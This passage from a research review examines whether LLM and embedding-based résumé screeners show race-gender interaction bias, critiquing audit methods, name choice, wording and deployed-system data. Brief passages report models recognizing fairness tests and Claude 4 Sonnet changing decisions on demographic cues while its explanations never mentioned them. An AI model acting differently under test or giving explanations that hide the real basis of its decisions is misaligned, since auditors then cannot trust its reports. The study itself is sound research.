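A high score means the word lies closer to the names in *A*. Guo and Caliskan looked for words that scored above a threshold when they compared Black women's names, such as Keisha and Latoya, with those of other groups. They then removed any word that also scored above the threshold for Black people in general or for women in general, and called the remaining words emergent.

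Guo and Caliskan tested the method on 98 words, a mix of unrelated words and stereotypes that students had listed in Ghavami and Peplau's study. Nine of the 98 were emergent stereotypes of Black women according to the students' lists, including "aggressive", "assertive", "confident" and "unfeminine". The method classified 84.7% of the words correctly, which Guo and Caliskan compare with a 9.2% rate for random guessing. But 9.2% is just the share of words that were emergent stereotypes, and a program that labeled no words as emergent would be right about the other 89, or 90.8%. Guo and Caliskan chose thresholds that balance hits against false alarms, so an accuracy below 90.8% doesn't mean that the method found nothing, but the 84.7% is not good evidence that it works.

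A word can also count as emergent in this sense without any interaction between race and gender. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a word scores 0.3 for Black people and 0.3 for women. Those scores could add up to 0.6 for Black women compared with White men, and the word would count as emergent. Even a stereotype that does reflect an interaction would not always lower an applicant's score, since "assertive" and "confident" could help someone who applies for a management job.

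Guo and Caliskan also tested four early language models, in which the numbers representing a word change with the sentence around it. They drew sentences from Reddit comments and averaged their results over thousands of samples. They report the strongest bias in tests of combined groups, such as Black women compared with White men. But those two groups differ in both race and gender, so the two biases could produce a large gap just by adding together. The tests also used words that people associate with one group or the other.

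An appendix gives a better test, because it compares every pair of groups on how closely their names are linked to pleasant words. The table below turns those comparisons into interaction contrasts. The gaps are in standard deviations, and a negative gap means Black names were less closely linked to pleasant words than White names.

| | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race gap among women | −0.09 | −0.50 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
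| Race gap among men | −0.57 | −0.40 | −0.04 | +0.34 |
| Contrast | +0.48 | −0.10 | +0.19 | −0.14 |

The contrasts are rough because each comparison has its own standard deviation. Their signs stayed the same when Guo and Caliskan used the same sentences for every model, but the signs differ between models. ELMo's results fit the view that Black men bear an extra penalty, while BERT's lean slightly the other way.

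In GPT-2, White men's names had the weakest link to pleasant words. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and had no alignment training, so a preference for Black and female names might not require such training. This is weak evidence, though, because GPT-2 also linked weapons more closely than musical instruments to pleasant words, so the measure may not capture pleasantness at all.

### Which groups the words describe

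*Unequal Representations* (2020) tested the idea behind intersectional invisibility more directly. Both GloVe and BERT implicitly represented women as White and Black people as masculine. A screening model with the same pattern could overlook Black women, as the invisibility hypothesis suggests.

In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) counted the words associated with each combination of race and gender. They sorted words into four quadrants by whether each word was closer to terms for White or Black people, and to terms for men or women. Of 100 personality traits in GloVe embeddings, 59% fell in the quadrant for White men and 5% in the quadrant for Black women.

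The separate race and gender imbalances nearly account for the 5% of traits in the quadrant for Black women, so that figure is little evidence that Black women are specially invisible. Of all the traits, 11% were closer to Black people and 35% were closer to women. If race and gender were unrelated, 0.11 × 0.35, or about 4%, would fall in that quadrant. The method also scores each word on separately built race and gender scales, so it cannot detect a stereotype that belongs only to the combination. Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for theories that treat intersectionality as non-additive.

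They checked the method against American employment data for 143 occupations. The embeddings placed 59% of the occupations in the White men's quadrant, compared with 48% in the employment data, and 9% in the Black women's quadrant, compared with 5%. The embeddings were less accurate about individual occupations, placing only 57% in the correct quadrant, or 69% of those with a clear demographic majority.

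The results also depend on the text and the type of model. In GloVe embeddings built from Wikipedia and other text, Black women's share of traits was 23%. In BERT, White women had the largest share, between 45% and 61%, under all three ways of extracting the embeddings. A hiring model trained on different text could therefore learn a different pattern.

Charlesworth and colleagues also rated how positive each group's traits were, after adjusting the scales so that the quadrants held more similar numbers of words. The positive share was 56% for White men, 50% for White women, 43% for Black men and 48% for Black women. The contrast is (48 − 50) − (43 − 56) = +11 points, which is consistent with a heavier penalty for Black men. But the four quadrants held a total of only 100 words, so the contrast has a standard error of about 20 points.

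### Whether word associations predict hiring scores

A stereotype in a model, however well measured, affects applicants only if it changes their scores. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) tested this link by making embeddings more or less biased and measuring the effect on systems built from them. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), which re-examined the question using word lists matched to each task, reports that the earlier study usually found no correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in those systems. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) warns that making a language model fairer may not fix bias in the systems that use it.

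These studies did not test hiring, but Armstrong and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-3.5 between the stereotypes in the résumés it wrote and the scores it gave finished résumés.

The link should be closer in a screener like the one Wilson and Caliskan tested, because its score is the similarity between the résumé and the job description. Still, a name is only a few words of a long résumé, and their results changed when they shortened the rest. A stereotype in the training text could therefore cause an interaction in hiring, but researchers have to measure the hiring scores to know whether it has any effect.

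### Fourteen models released over three years

The case for alignment training rests partly on how models have changed over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan tested fourteen models from eight developers. They took about 6,000 entry-level American job postings and created four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a White name and the other a Black name. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone screen. For thirteen of the models, they also compared men with women of the same race, using 48,048 pairs per model.

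The table gives the gaps in percentage points. An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | Black minus White | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.12* | −1.92* |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.14 | −0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.16 | +0.53* |
| GPT-oss-120b | +0.16 | +0.68* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +0.35 | +5.80* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.37* | +0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.40* | not tested |
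| GPT-4o mini | +0.61* | +1.85* |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.67* | +0.18* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.70* | +0.41* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +1.04* | +2.12* |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +1.04* | +0.63* |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.60* | +0.67* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.01* | +0.84* |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model from 2023 and the only one that significantly favored White names or men's names. The smallest significant gaps are less certain, because the race gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast and the gender gap for Gemma 4 31B are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models.

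The researchers suggest that early models reproduced a preference for White names from their training text, that alignment training then pushed later models past neutrality, and that better methods have since brought some models back toward it. OpenAI's three small proprietary models fit this account, moving from −2.12 to +0.61 and then to +0.14 on race.

The study did not include base models, and successive models differ in training text and size as well as alignment training. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an aligned chat model, did not prefer Black names, so alignment does not always produce that preference. The type of model also matters, since the two Llama models came out within months of each other but had race gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points.

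The researchers see the correlation between the race and gender gaps as a sign of a common cause. The correlation is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both gaps, but about −0.1 without GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the newer models, the ones that most favor Black names are not the ones that most favor women's names. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest gender gap but no significant race gap. This suggests that whatever shifted these models did not affect race and gender equally.

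None of these figures is an interaction contrast, but the researchers could calculate one by splitting the gender test by race.

The data would be precise enough for a contrast of 0.3 to 0.7 points to be significant, before allowing for differences between individual names. With two equal halves, the standard error of the contrast is about twice that of the average gender gap, or 0.16 to 0.34 points depending on the model. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the +1.7 points implied by An and colleagues' figures at a cut-off of 80 would be about eight standard errors from zero. The comparison would need some care because GPT-3.5 Turbo answered yes for 91% of applicants here, and a lenient standard can change the contrast by itself.

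All four rates should also come from the gender test. GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the gender test, so mixing rates from the two tests could give a misleading contrast.

### Realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found much larger gaps in the same direction. They gave models more than 100 real résumés for information technology jobs, changing the names and pronouns, and included one of four instructions against bias in every prompt. The gaps were mostly close to zero with a simple job description, but rose to as much as 12 percentage points when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps consistently favored Black over White applicants and women over men.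 For Mistral Small 24B, adding a description of Meta's culture raised the race gap from 2 to 11 points.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps were similar in size when that language was removed from the prompts. The instructions against bias could also have led models to compensate for discrimination. But even when one instruction explicitly prohibited favoring historically disadvantaged groups, all seven models tested on the Meta prompt accepted Black applicants at higher rates than White applicants, by 1.8 to 10.8 points. Such wording is therefore unlikely to fully explain the preference. However, all the models had undergone alignment training, so the experiment cannot show whether the preference began there.

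The models' explanations gave no sign of the preference either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signals changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed names and listed membership in a college's alumni network. Models favored applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Morehouse is a men's college, so its results alone would indicate whether the advantage extends to Black men, but the researchers combined them with Howard's.

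### Removing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also reduced the gaps by changing the models' internal states, the numbers that a model computes as it reads a résumé. Using a separate set of invented scenarios, they found the average difference between the states for Black and White people, and between those for men and women. This gave one direction for race and one for gender. While the model read a résumé, they moved its state to the midpoint between the groups along both directions. Averaged over the four instructions, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5 points in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two others.

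The method would not necessarily remove an interaction. Let *r* be +1 for Black applicants and −1 for White ones, and let *s* be +1 for women and −1 for men. The average internal state for each of the four groups can then be written as

**h** = **m** + *r***a** + *s***b** + *rs***c**

where **m** is the overall average, **a** is the shift for race, **b** is the shift for gender, and **c** is the part that depends on the combination. With equal numbers of men and women, the average difference between Black and White applicants is 2**a**, because **c** cancels out. For the same reason, the gender difference is 2**b**. The edit therefore targets **a** and **b**, and any part of **c** that points in another direction remains.

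An interaction could remain after the edit even if the overall race and gender gaps are small, because opposite race gaps among men and women can cancel out in the totals. Karvonen and Marks report only the totals by race and by gender, and leave intersectional bias to future work. A nonzero contrast among the four rates after the edit would be good evidence that the model represents some combinations of race and gender separately. If the edit removed the contrast too, the interaction probably came from how the model used its separate race and gender signals.

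### When both effects are advantages

Most of the hypotheses about extra penalties assume that being Black and being a woman each lower an applicant's chances. If a model instead favors Black applicants and women, adding the two effects ranks Black women first and White men last.

If a model favors Black applicants and women on average, and the four groups are equal in size, it must favor Black women over White men, whatever the interaction. The average race gap plus the average gender gap equals the difference between the rates for Black women and White men, because the rates for White women and Black men cancel out. Black women therefore cannot rank last in such a model. An interaction that disadvantages them could only make their lead over White women smaller than Black men's lead over White men, or turn it into a deficit.

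With Meta's description and the first instruction against bias, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 64.2% of Black applicants and 52.9% of White ones in Karvonen and Marks's results, and 63.3% of women and 53.8% of men. Different sets of rates for Black women, Black men, White women and White men could produce these averages. Each row below is an invented set that would produce all four.

| Possible pattern | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Contrast |
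|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects add | 48.1 | 57.7 | 59.4 | 69.0 | 0 |
| Almost only Black women gain | 53.8 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 74.6 | +22.5 |
| White men trail everyone else | 42.5 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 63.3 | −22.5 |

Black women lead White men by about 21 points in every row. The rows differ in the results for White women and Black men. In the middle row, Black applicants appear to have an 11-point advantage in the totals, but Black men get no benefit from it.

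A penalty confined to Black men would be easy to recognize in such a model. If the advantages for being Black and for being a woman simply added, Black men could not rank below White men, so that ranking alone would establish an interaction. Ranking can't establish one for Black women in a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, because adding the race and gender penalties already predicts that they come last. The gaps in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* put them about 4 points behind White men in that model.

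For Black men to fall behind White men, the interaction between race and gender must exceed twice the average race gap. That threshold is about 0.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 6 points for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that looks nearly neutral on race could therefore penalize Black men because of a small interaction.

### Comparing a base model with its aligned version

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare the interaction contrast in a base model and its aligned version, giving both the same résumés and the same names for each of the four groups. The two versions share their original training text, so a change in the contrast must come from the later training. The contrast should already exist in the base model if text is the source, and should appear or change sign only after alignment if alignment is the source.

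Alignment could also reveal an interaction that the model learned from its training text. Alignment makes models respond more strongly to everything on a résumé, and that alone could make a small interaction larger. Researchers should measure the interaction relative to the effect of a qualification, such as a year of education, before and after alignment. If alignment only amplified an interaction learned from text, its relative size would stay about the same.

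The existing matched comparisons do not fit simple amplification well. Wang and colleagues found no significant average interaction in either version, and the contrasts that Bone and colleagues report for ten base models have almost no correlation with those of their aligned versions (about −0.05). With only ten families and some imprecise estimates, a moderate relationship could still exist. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared expertise scores across demographic groups and occupations. By contrast, it found that instruction tuning, a common form of alignment training, generally raised the scores but did not substantially change the order of the groups. Those scores do not measure hiring decisions, but the finding is a reason not to assume that alignment overrides everything a model learned from text.

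Testing the model after each step of alignment would narrow down the cause further. Bone and colleagues did this for age with the Olmo models, whose developer publishes intermediate versions. They traced the increased bias against older applicants to supervised fine-tuning, the step in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Researchers could use the same versions to find the step at which a contrast between race and gender appears.

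Olmo's alignment data is also public, so researchers can search it for a cause of the pattern. Wang and colleagues examined 110,295 examples from its safety training and found that 5.8% mentioned gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. The differences were larger in text that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. This partly matches the hiring results, in which alignment raised the scores of women and Black candidates but not those of disabled candidates.

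Counting how often alignment data discusses Black women and Black men could indicate whether alignment training is likely to treat the combinations unevenly. If most examples discuss race and gender separately, the model may learn separate preferences whose effects roughly add, but if many discuss Black women specifically, it may learn an additional preference for them. A count alone would not establish the cause. Researchers could test it by training copies of one base model on alignment data that differs only in how often it discusses each combination, then comparing selection rates for the four race and gender combinations.

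## Whether the result survives a change of names, wording and format

An interaction is worth explaining only if it still appears when researchers change the names or reword the prompt. These choices affect the interaction contrast more than an overall race gap, because each of the four groups has its own list of names, and one unusual list is enough to produce a contrast.

### What names signal besides race and gender

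Names also suggest class, age and national origin. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of perceived race for 1,000 American first names and of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 first names. Ratings of these characteristics varied widely even among names that signal the same race and gender.

*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 11,530 people about 1,000 combinations of first and last names. On average, respondents expected people with Black names to have less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with White names. The gap in perceived class was much smaller when the survey mentioned an Ivy League degree, but some gap remained even when respondents knew a person's education. So listing degrees on a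 résumé may not cancel what the applicant's name suggests about class.

A class gap between Black and White names can distort the measured race gap, but it changes the contrast only if it differs between men's and women's names. Suppose a model ignores race and gender and adds *k* points for each point of perceived class. The contrast is then

*k* × [(Black women's class − White women's class) − (Black men's class − White men's class)]

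If perceived class averages 6 for both White lists, 5 for the Black women's names and 4 for the Black men's, the bracket equals (−1) − (−2) = +1. With *k* = 2, the contrast is +2, so an auditor could report an extra penalty on Black men even though the model responds only to class.

Lists of names that match on race can easily differ in mothers' education. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, used New York birth records to compare names. About 92% of boys named DaQuan and 92% of boys named Jabari had Black mothers, but only 12.8% of the mothers of boys named DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% for Jabari. Of the 89 audits Gaddis found, fewer than one in five had tested how people perceive the names.

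Choosing more middle-class names doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can weaken the racial signal. In a survey that 7,881 people completed, respondents were less likely to perceive names such as Jalen and Nia as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha, which less educated Black mothers more often choose. A contrast can also arise because the men's and women's names signal race unequally. In the New York records, 80% of children named Jamal and 56% of those named Keisha had Black mothers. If employers recognized the names as Black at those rates and took 5 points from everyone they thought was Black, the race gap would be −4.0 points for Jamal and −2.8 for Keisha. The contrast would be +1.2, even though the penalty was the same for men and women.

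Models can also miss the race that a name is meant to signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to guess the race of invented applicants. The models identified Black applicants as Black in 46% of answers when given only a title and a name, and in 98.5% when given the full profile, which listed Black professional organizations.

The ages that names suggest could also create a false contrast. The White women's names that Gaddis tested include both Joan and Katelyn, which suggest different generations, and Bone and colleagues found that models were biased against older applicants. A name's frequency can also matter. Wilson and Caliskan found an overall preference for White names, but it reversed when the names were equally common.

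It is debatable whether researchers should remove class from the signal. A summary from IZA, a labor economics institute, describes a survey in which 1,500 Americans judged 30 first names. When respondents perceived a name as Black, they also expected the person to be less educated, less productive and less trustworthy. If recruiters draw these conclusions from race itself, then holding perceived class constant removes part of the discrimination. That is a good reason to keep typical names when measuring the overall race gap. It is a weaker reason to keep them when comparing the race gap between men and women, where a difference may exist only because the researcher happened to pick more working-class names for one gender.

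### More names and better-matched names

Using more names reduces the effect of any one of them. If the effects of names within a group have a standard deviation of τ, and each group has *J* names, this variation alone gives the contrast a standard error of 2τ/√*J*. If τ is 2 percentage points, the standard error is 2.8 points with two names per group, as in Braun and colleagues' experiment. It falls to 1.8 points with five names, 0.6 with 40 and 0.2 with 500, about the number Bone and colleagues used.

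A regression can include this uncertainty through name-level random effects, which treat the chosen names as a sample from a larger set, estimate how much names within a group differ, and widen the confidence interval to match. This can fail when the data contain little information about individual names. Vohra and Ravikiran had four times as much data in one part of their study as in another, but a model with random effects gave a confidence interval five times wider for the larger part. Each name belonged to only one race, and the model had attributed variation to differences between names when it could not separate those differences from race. They switched to a simpler model for that comparison.

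Leaving out each name in turn is easier to interpret. If one of a group's 20 names scores 10 points below the average of the other 19, dropping it raises the group's mean by half a point and moves the contrast by the same amount. With five names per group, the shift would be 2 points. If the contrast changes sign when one name is dropped, the result depends on that name.

None of these methods corrects a difference shared by a whole list. If nearly all the Black men's names suggest a lower class than the Black women's, adding more names of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but no less biased. Researchers can instead choose names by their ratings. *Validated Names Selection* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides a database of 600 names that 4,026 people rated for race, citizenship, income and education. Researchers can measure the contrast without matching perceived class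 across all four groups, as long as the gap in perceived class between Black and White names is the same among men and women. However, a model may associate different things with these names than the human raters did.

### Five current models and three formats

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the format of the question changes the result. In an earlier benchmark about charitable aid, models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalized some minority groups when ranking requests side by side. If the same happened in hiring, it could explain why audits disagree.

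The study used 12 invented profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage. Each profile appeared under 40 full names from Elder and Hayes's database, five for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. Five models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applicants in groups of four. Including the additional checks, the study made 40,726 requests.

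In every domain and format, the researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men. None of the differences in these 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants' (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092), and their shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower (−0.5 to +0.2). The ranking data put any penalty for Black applicants in hiring at no more than about 0.05 of a position. The rankings in lending and triage were too imprecise to set a similar limit.

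These comparisons cover race and gender separately, so the study did not test whether they interact. Race gaps that run in opposite directions for women and men, like those An and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, could cancel out in its results.

The existing data could provide a fairly precise test. The standard error of the race gap in shortlisting was 0.17 percentage points, and the standard error of the contrast should be about twice that, or 0.33. With that standard error, the study could detect a contrast of about 0.9 points with 80% power. The +1.7 points implied by An and colleagues' results would be about five standard errors from zero. Vohra and Ravikiran say they are releasing the raw responses, so other researchers could run this test, though it would cover only 12 hiring profiles.

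The choice of individual names mattered little in this study. Differences between names had a standard deviation of only 0.004 outcome standard deviations, and leaving out any one name moved the main results by at most 0.02. If the 0.004 estimate is right, variation between names would add almost nothing to the uncertainty of a contrast, even with five names per group.

The null result is compatible with the preferences for women and Black candidates that other audits have found in aligned models. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts, whereas Karvonen and Marks found large gaps mainly after adding realistic details such as a company's culture. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties in the rankings. Wang and colleagues made models choose one of two candidates, which can reveal a preference too weak to show up when ties are allowed.

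### Order, wording and recognition of the test

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. The confidence interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the order effect is not clearly larger. An audit can cancel the order effect by placing each group in each position equally often. If it always listed White men first, the order effect would look like a preference for them and would also change the interaction contrast.

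Rewording the instructions at first seemed to matter much more. With one new wording, Black applicants' ratings appeared to fall 0.32 points below White applicants'. But the smaller sample used for this test had paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones paired with White names. In a comparison of the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to −0.01. The result was also near zero in a new sample that paired each application equally often with each group. The same mistake could create a false interaction if only one of the four groups received weaker résumés.

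Models may also respond differently when they recognize a test. To check whether they recognized this one, the researchers showed each model a request it had received earlier, in a fresh session, and asked what the request was for. When the request contained four profiles that differed only in their names, every model chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options. When asked to answer in their own words, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

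The models ranked all four applicants equally in all of these obvious tests. They also tied every set in which the names signaled a single group and only a hobby or neighborhood differed, and they called those sets fairness tests just as often. The ties therefore don't show that the models were hiding a preference. They may have tied the applicants because they recognized a test or because the qualifications were identical, and the design can't separate the two explanations. When ties are allowed, comparing equally qualified applicants side by side reveals little about a model's preferences.

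Varying the applicants' qualifications largely concealed the test's purpose. In their own words, the models described only 2% of these sets as fairness tests. When given a multiple-choice question, they chose that answer for 70% of the sets, but also for 74% of similar sets with no demographic comparison, so the question seems to have suggested the answer. No model volunteered that the request was a fairness test when applications were shown singly. Models recognizing the test is therefore a greater concern for obvious side-by-side comparisons than for the single-résumé scoring that An and colleagues and Lippens used, though they tested much older models.

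### The contrast in salary estimates

Keita and colleagues collected salary estimates for twelve versions of each résumé, in enough detail to calculate a contrast under three wordings of the instruction. The instruction was to base the estimate on the entire profile, on the name and pronouns, or on the name only. The prompt always included the full profile, and only the opening words of the instruction changed.

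When models considered the entire profile, the male version had the higher average estimate in every racial group. The contrast is the male advantage among White versions minus that among Black versions, which for DeepSeek is $1,898 − $2,326 = −$428. The table gives the contrasts in dollars for models playing an ordinary recruiter, with rough standard errors in parentheses.

| Model | Entire profile | Name and pronouns | Name only |
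|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +182 (300) | +169 (250) | −210 (250) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −248 (200) | −23 (250) | −74 (250) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −428 (350) | +1,892 (450) | +1,286 (400) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +313 (700) | −1,220 (800) | −1,063 (850) |
| Mistral 7B | −1,986 (900) | +578 (550) | −111 (600) |

Keita and colleagues did not test these contrasts. The standard errors come from the precision of their average gender gap, assuming the gaps in the six groups are equally noisy and independent. If the gaps for one résumé tend to rise and fall together, the true standard errors are smaller.

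With the entire profile, only Mistral's contrast is more than two standard errors from zero, and it would not be significant after correction for five tests. Most of that contrast comes from an advantage for Black men. Mistral's estimates were $1,800 higher for Black men than for White men, but only $210 lower for Black women than for White women.

DeepSeek's results depend heavily on the instruction. Its contrast is slightly negative under the entire-profile instruction but clearly positive under the other two. With DeepSeek in the role of a senior human resources expert, the name-only contrast was −$741, whereas it was positive in the role of an ordinary recruiter. Some settings may also have differed between the two roles, so the role may not be the only cause.

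The racial comparison is also imperfect. Models identified White profiles as White in only 8% of answers and usually answered that race could not be determined, so the comparison is closer to one between Black applicants and applicants of unstated race. The Black profiles also mentioned engineering societies and science mentoring, which might raise a salary estimate regardless of race. These details were the same for men and women, so they cancel out when the racial gap among women is compared with the gap among men, unless a model weights them differently by gender.

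### Separating names from descriptions

The male and female versions differed in more than names. Each had a line with the applicant's name, title and pronouns, and later used gendered descriptions, such as "decisive" for a man or "empathetic" for a woman.

To separate the effect of the name line from that of the gendered descriptions, Keita and colleagues selected 300 résumés and made four versions of each for Black applicants and four for White applicants. The four versions combined a male or female name line with male-coded or female-coded descriptions. Comparing versions that differ only in the name line, or only in the descriptions, isolates the effect of each. The two effects add up to the original difference between the male and female versions. The name, title and pronouns always changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

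For the ordinary recruiter, a male name line raised the estimate by $911 to $1,208 in three of four models. GPT-4o-mini's estimate was $329 lower with one, but the difference was not significant. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all four models, by $824 to $2,059. In DeepSeek, the name line added $1,208 and the descriptions added $842, for a total of $2,050.

Some of the descriptions also suggest different levels of seniority. A man could be a "senior manager" or "board committee chair", while a woman could be a "people manager" or "team lead". A model that favored more senior candidates would produce part of the male advantage without responding to gender.

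The descriptions were the same for every racial group, so they should distort the gender gap more than the difference in that gap between racial groups. The 300 résumés could provide a cleaner measure of that difference because their descriptions were identical, but Keita and colleagues averaged the results for Black and White applicants.

### Random variation between answers

A model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. *Bias in the Tails* measured this by running every prompt twice with different random seeds. Four models wrote nearly a million short summaries of résumés with names from eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary's first three sentences described the applicant's experience, and the fourth judged how well it matched the job.

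Changing the name had its largest effects mostly in the fourth sentence. But in 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name caused an unusually large change in that sentence, repeating the prompt with the same name did too. So a big difference between the results for two names on one résumé is weak evidence of a response to race or gender. Auditors should also run each name more than once and compare the changes between names with those between repeated runs.

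The study then had two of the four models, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, score the applicants. When the models read the résumés, average scores differed between the eight groups. When they read only the fourth sentence of the summaries, these differences became negligible, but scores for the same résumé under different names varied more. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of résumés whose scores differed by at least 2 points on a 10-point scale across names rose from 5.4% to 14.0%. Adding a summary step to a hiring system can therefore hide an average gap while making individual results more arbitrary. The main analysis does not test whether the race gap differs between men and women.

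### Whether audits mostly measure themselves

Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that audit results reflect the construction of the audit more than demographic bias, but their data support a weaker claim. Format made no detectable difference to the demographic gaps, wording made almost none when they compared the same applications, and the order effect was not reliably larger than the largest demographic difference. They do show that a poorly balanced test can create a false gap and that an obvious test can produce only ties.

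Interactions warrant more skepticism. In Rahul and colleagues' audit, the largest interaction weakened or disappeared in most models after rewording. For GPT-3.5, An and colleagues found an interaction with the opposite sign to the one Lippens found. DeepSeek's contrast changed sign when the instruction changed but the résumés stayed the same.

Some effects, however, do recur when the design stays fixed. The gaps that An and colleagues found kept their signs in 500 subsamples. The male salary advantage that Keita and colleagues found stayed positive for every model, role and racial group under 48 ways of analyzing the data. These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they used the same names and wording throughout, so they can't rule out effects specific to each study's design.

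Averaged over racial groups, the salary advantage was positive under all three instructions for every model and role, and significant in nearly every case. The race and gender contrast was much less stable. When the models played an ordinary recruiter, it changed sign between instructions in four of the five, although most of those contrasts could have been due to chance. The experiment therefore gives good evidence of a gender gap that survives rewording, but little evidence that an interaction between race and gender does.

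DeepSeek's three contrasts average about +$920. If we treat the three instructions as a sample of possible wordings, the standard error is about $700, so DeepSeek shows no clear interaction in general. But under two of the wordings, the contrast is at least three standard errors from zero. An employer who used one of those two wordings throughout would apply the same interaction to every applicant, even if another employer's prompt did not produce it.

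## What deployed systems and bias-audit rules can reveal

Screening systems in everyday use produce records of real applicants, so researchers don't have to choose names or write prompts. The largest published dataset covers 4.2 million applications, and New York City requires employers to publish selection figures for combined race and sex groups. Researchers can calculate an interaction contrast for a working system from either source, but they can't identify its cause from selection rates alone.

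### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of pymetrics, a company whose software screens applicants for other firms. The records cover applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. Employers were unlikely to consider applicants the model did not recommend.

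Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. That is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, below which American agencies generally treat a ratio as evidence of adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, counting adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 met that standard for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains that if a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns cancel out in the average.

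An appendix to the paper gives results for race and gender together, from which the contrast follows.

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions combined | 58.3% | 58.2% | 52.0% | 53.0% | +1.1 points |
| Average impact ratio across positions | 0.922 | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.803 | +0.009 |

In the top row, Black men have the lowest rate and the contrast is positive, as expected if Black men bear the extra penalty. The paper's figures imply about 68,000 applications from Black women and 85,000 from Black men, which would give the contrast a standard error of about 0.3 points if every application were independent. But the top row mixes people who applied for different jobs. The ratios in the bottom row compare people who applied for the same position, and there the contrast almost disappears. This check is rough because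 the sets of positions with enough data differ somewhat between groups, but it suggests that, on average, these models had a race gap of similar size among men and women.

Bommasani and colleagues calculated how many more applications the models would have recommended if, in the positions with adverse impact against each group, that group had been recommended at the same rate as the most recommended group. The shortfall was larger for Black women (11.5% of applications) than for Black men (10.1%), although fewer positions had adverse impact against Black women (56, compared with 71). Those 56 positions received 44% of Black women's applications, while the 71 positions with adverse impact against Black men received 35% of theirs. The shortfall therefore depends on where people applied as well as on how the models scored them. It also leaves out every position whose ratio was just above 0.8.

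The paper breaks down results by occupation only for race. Black applicants' average impact ratio ranged from 0.65 in architecture and engineering, which had only eight positions, to 0.94 in sales. The paper doesn't show whether the contrast varied by occupation, though the researchers could check this with their data.

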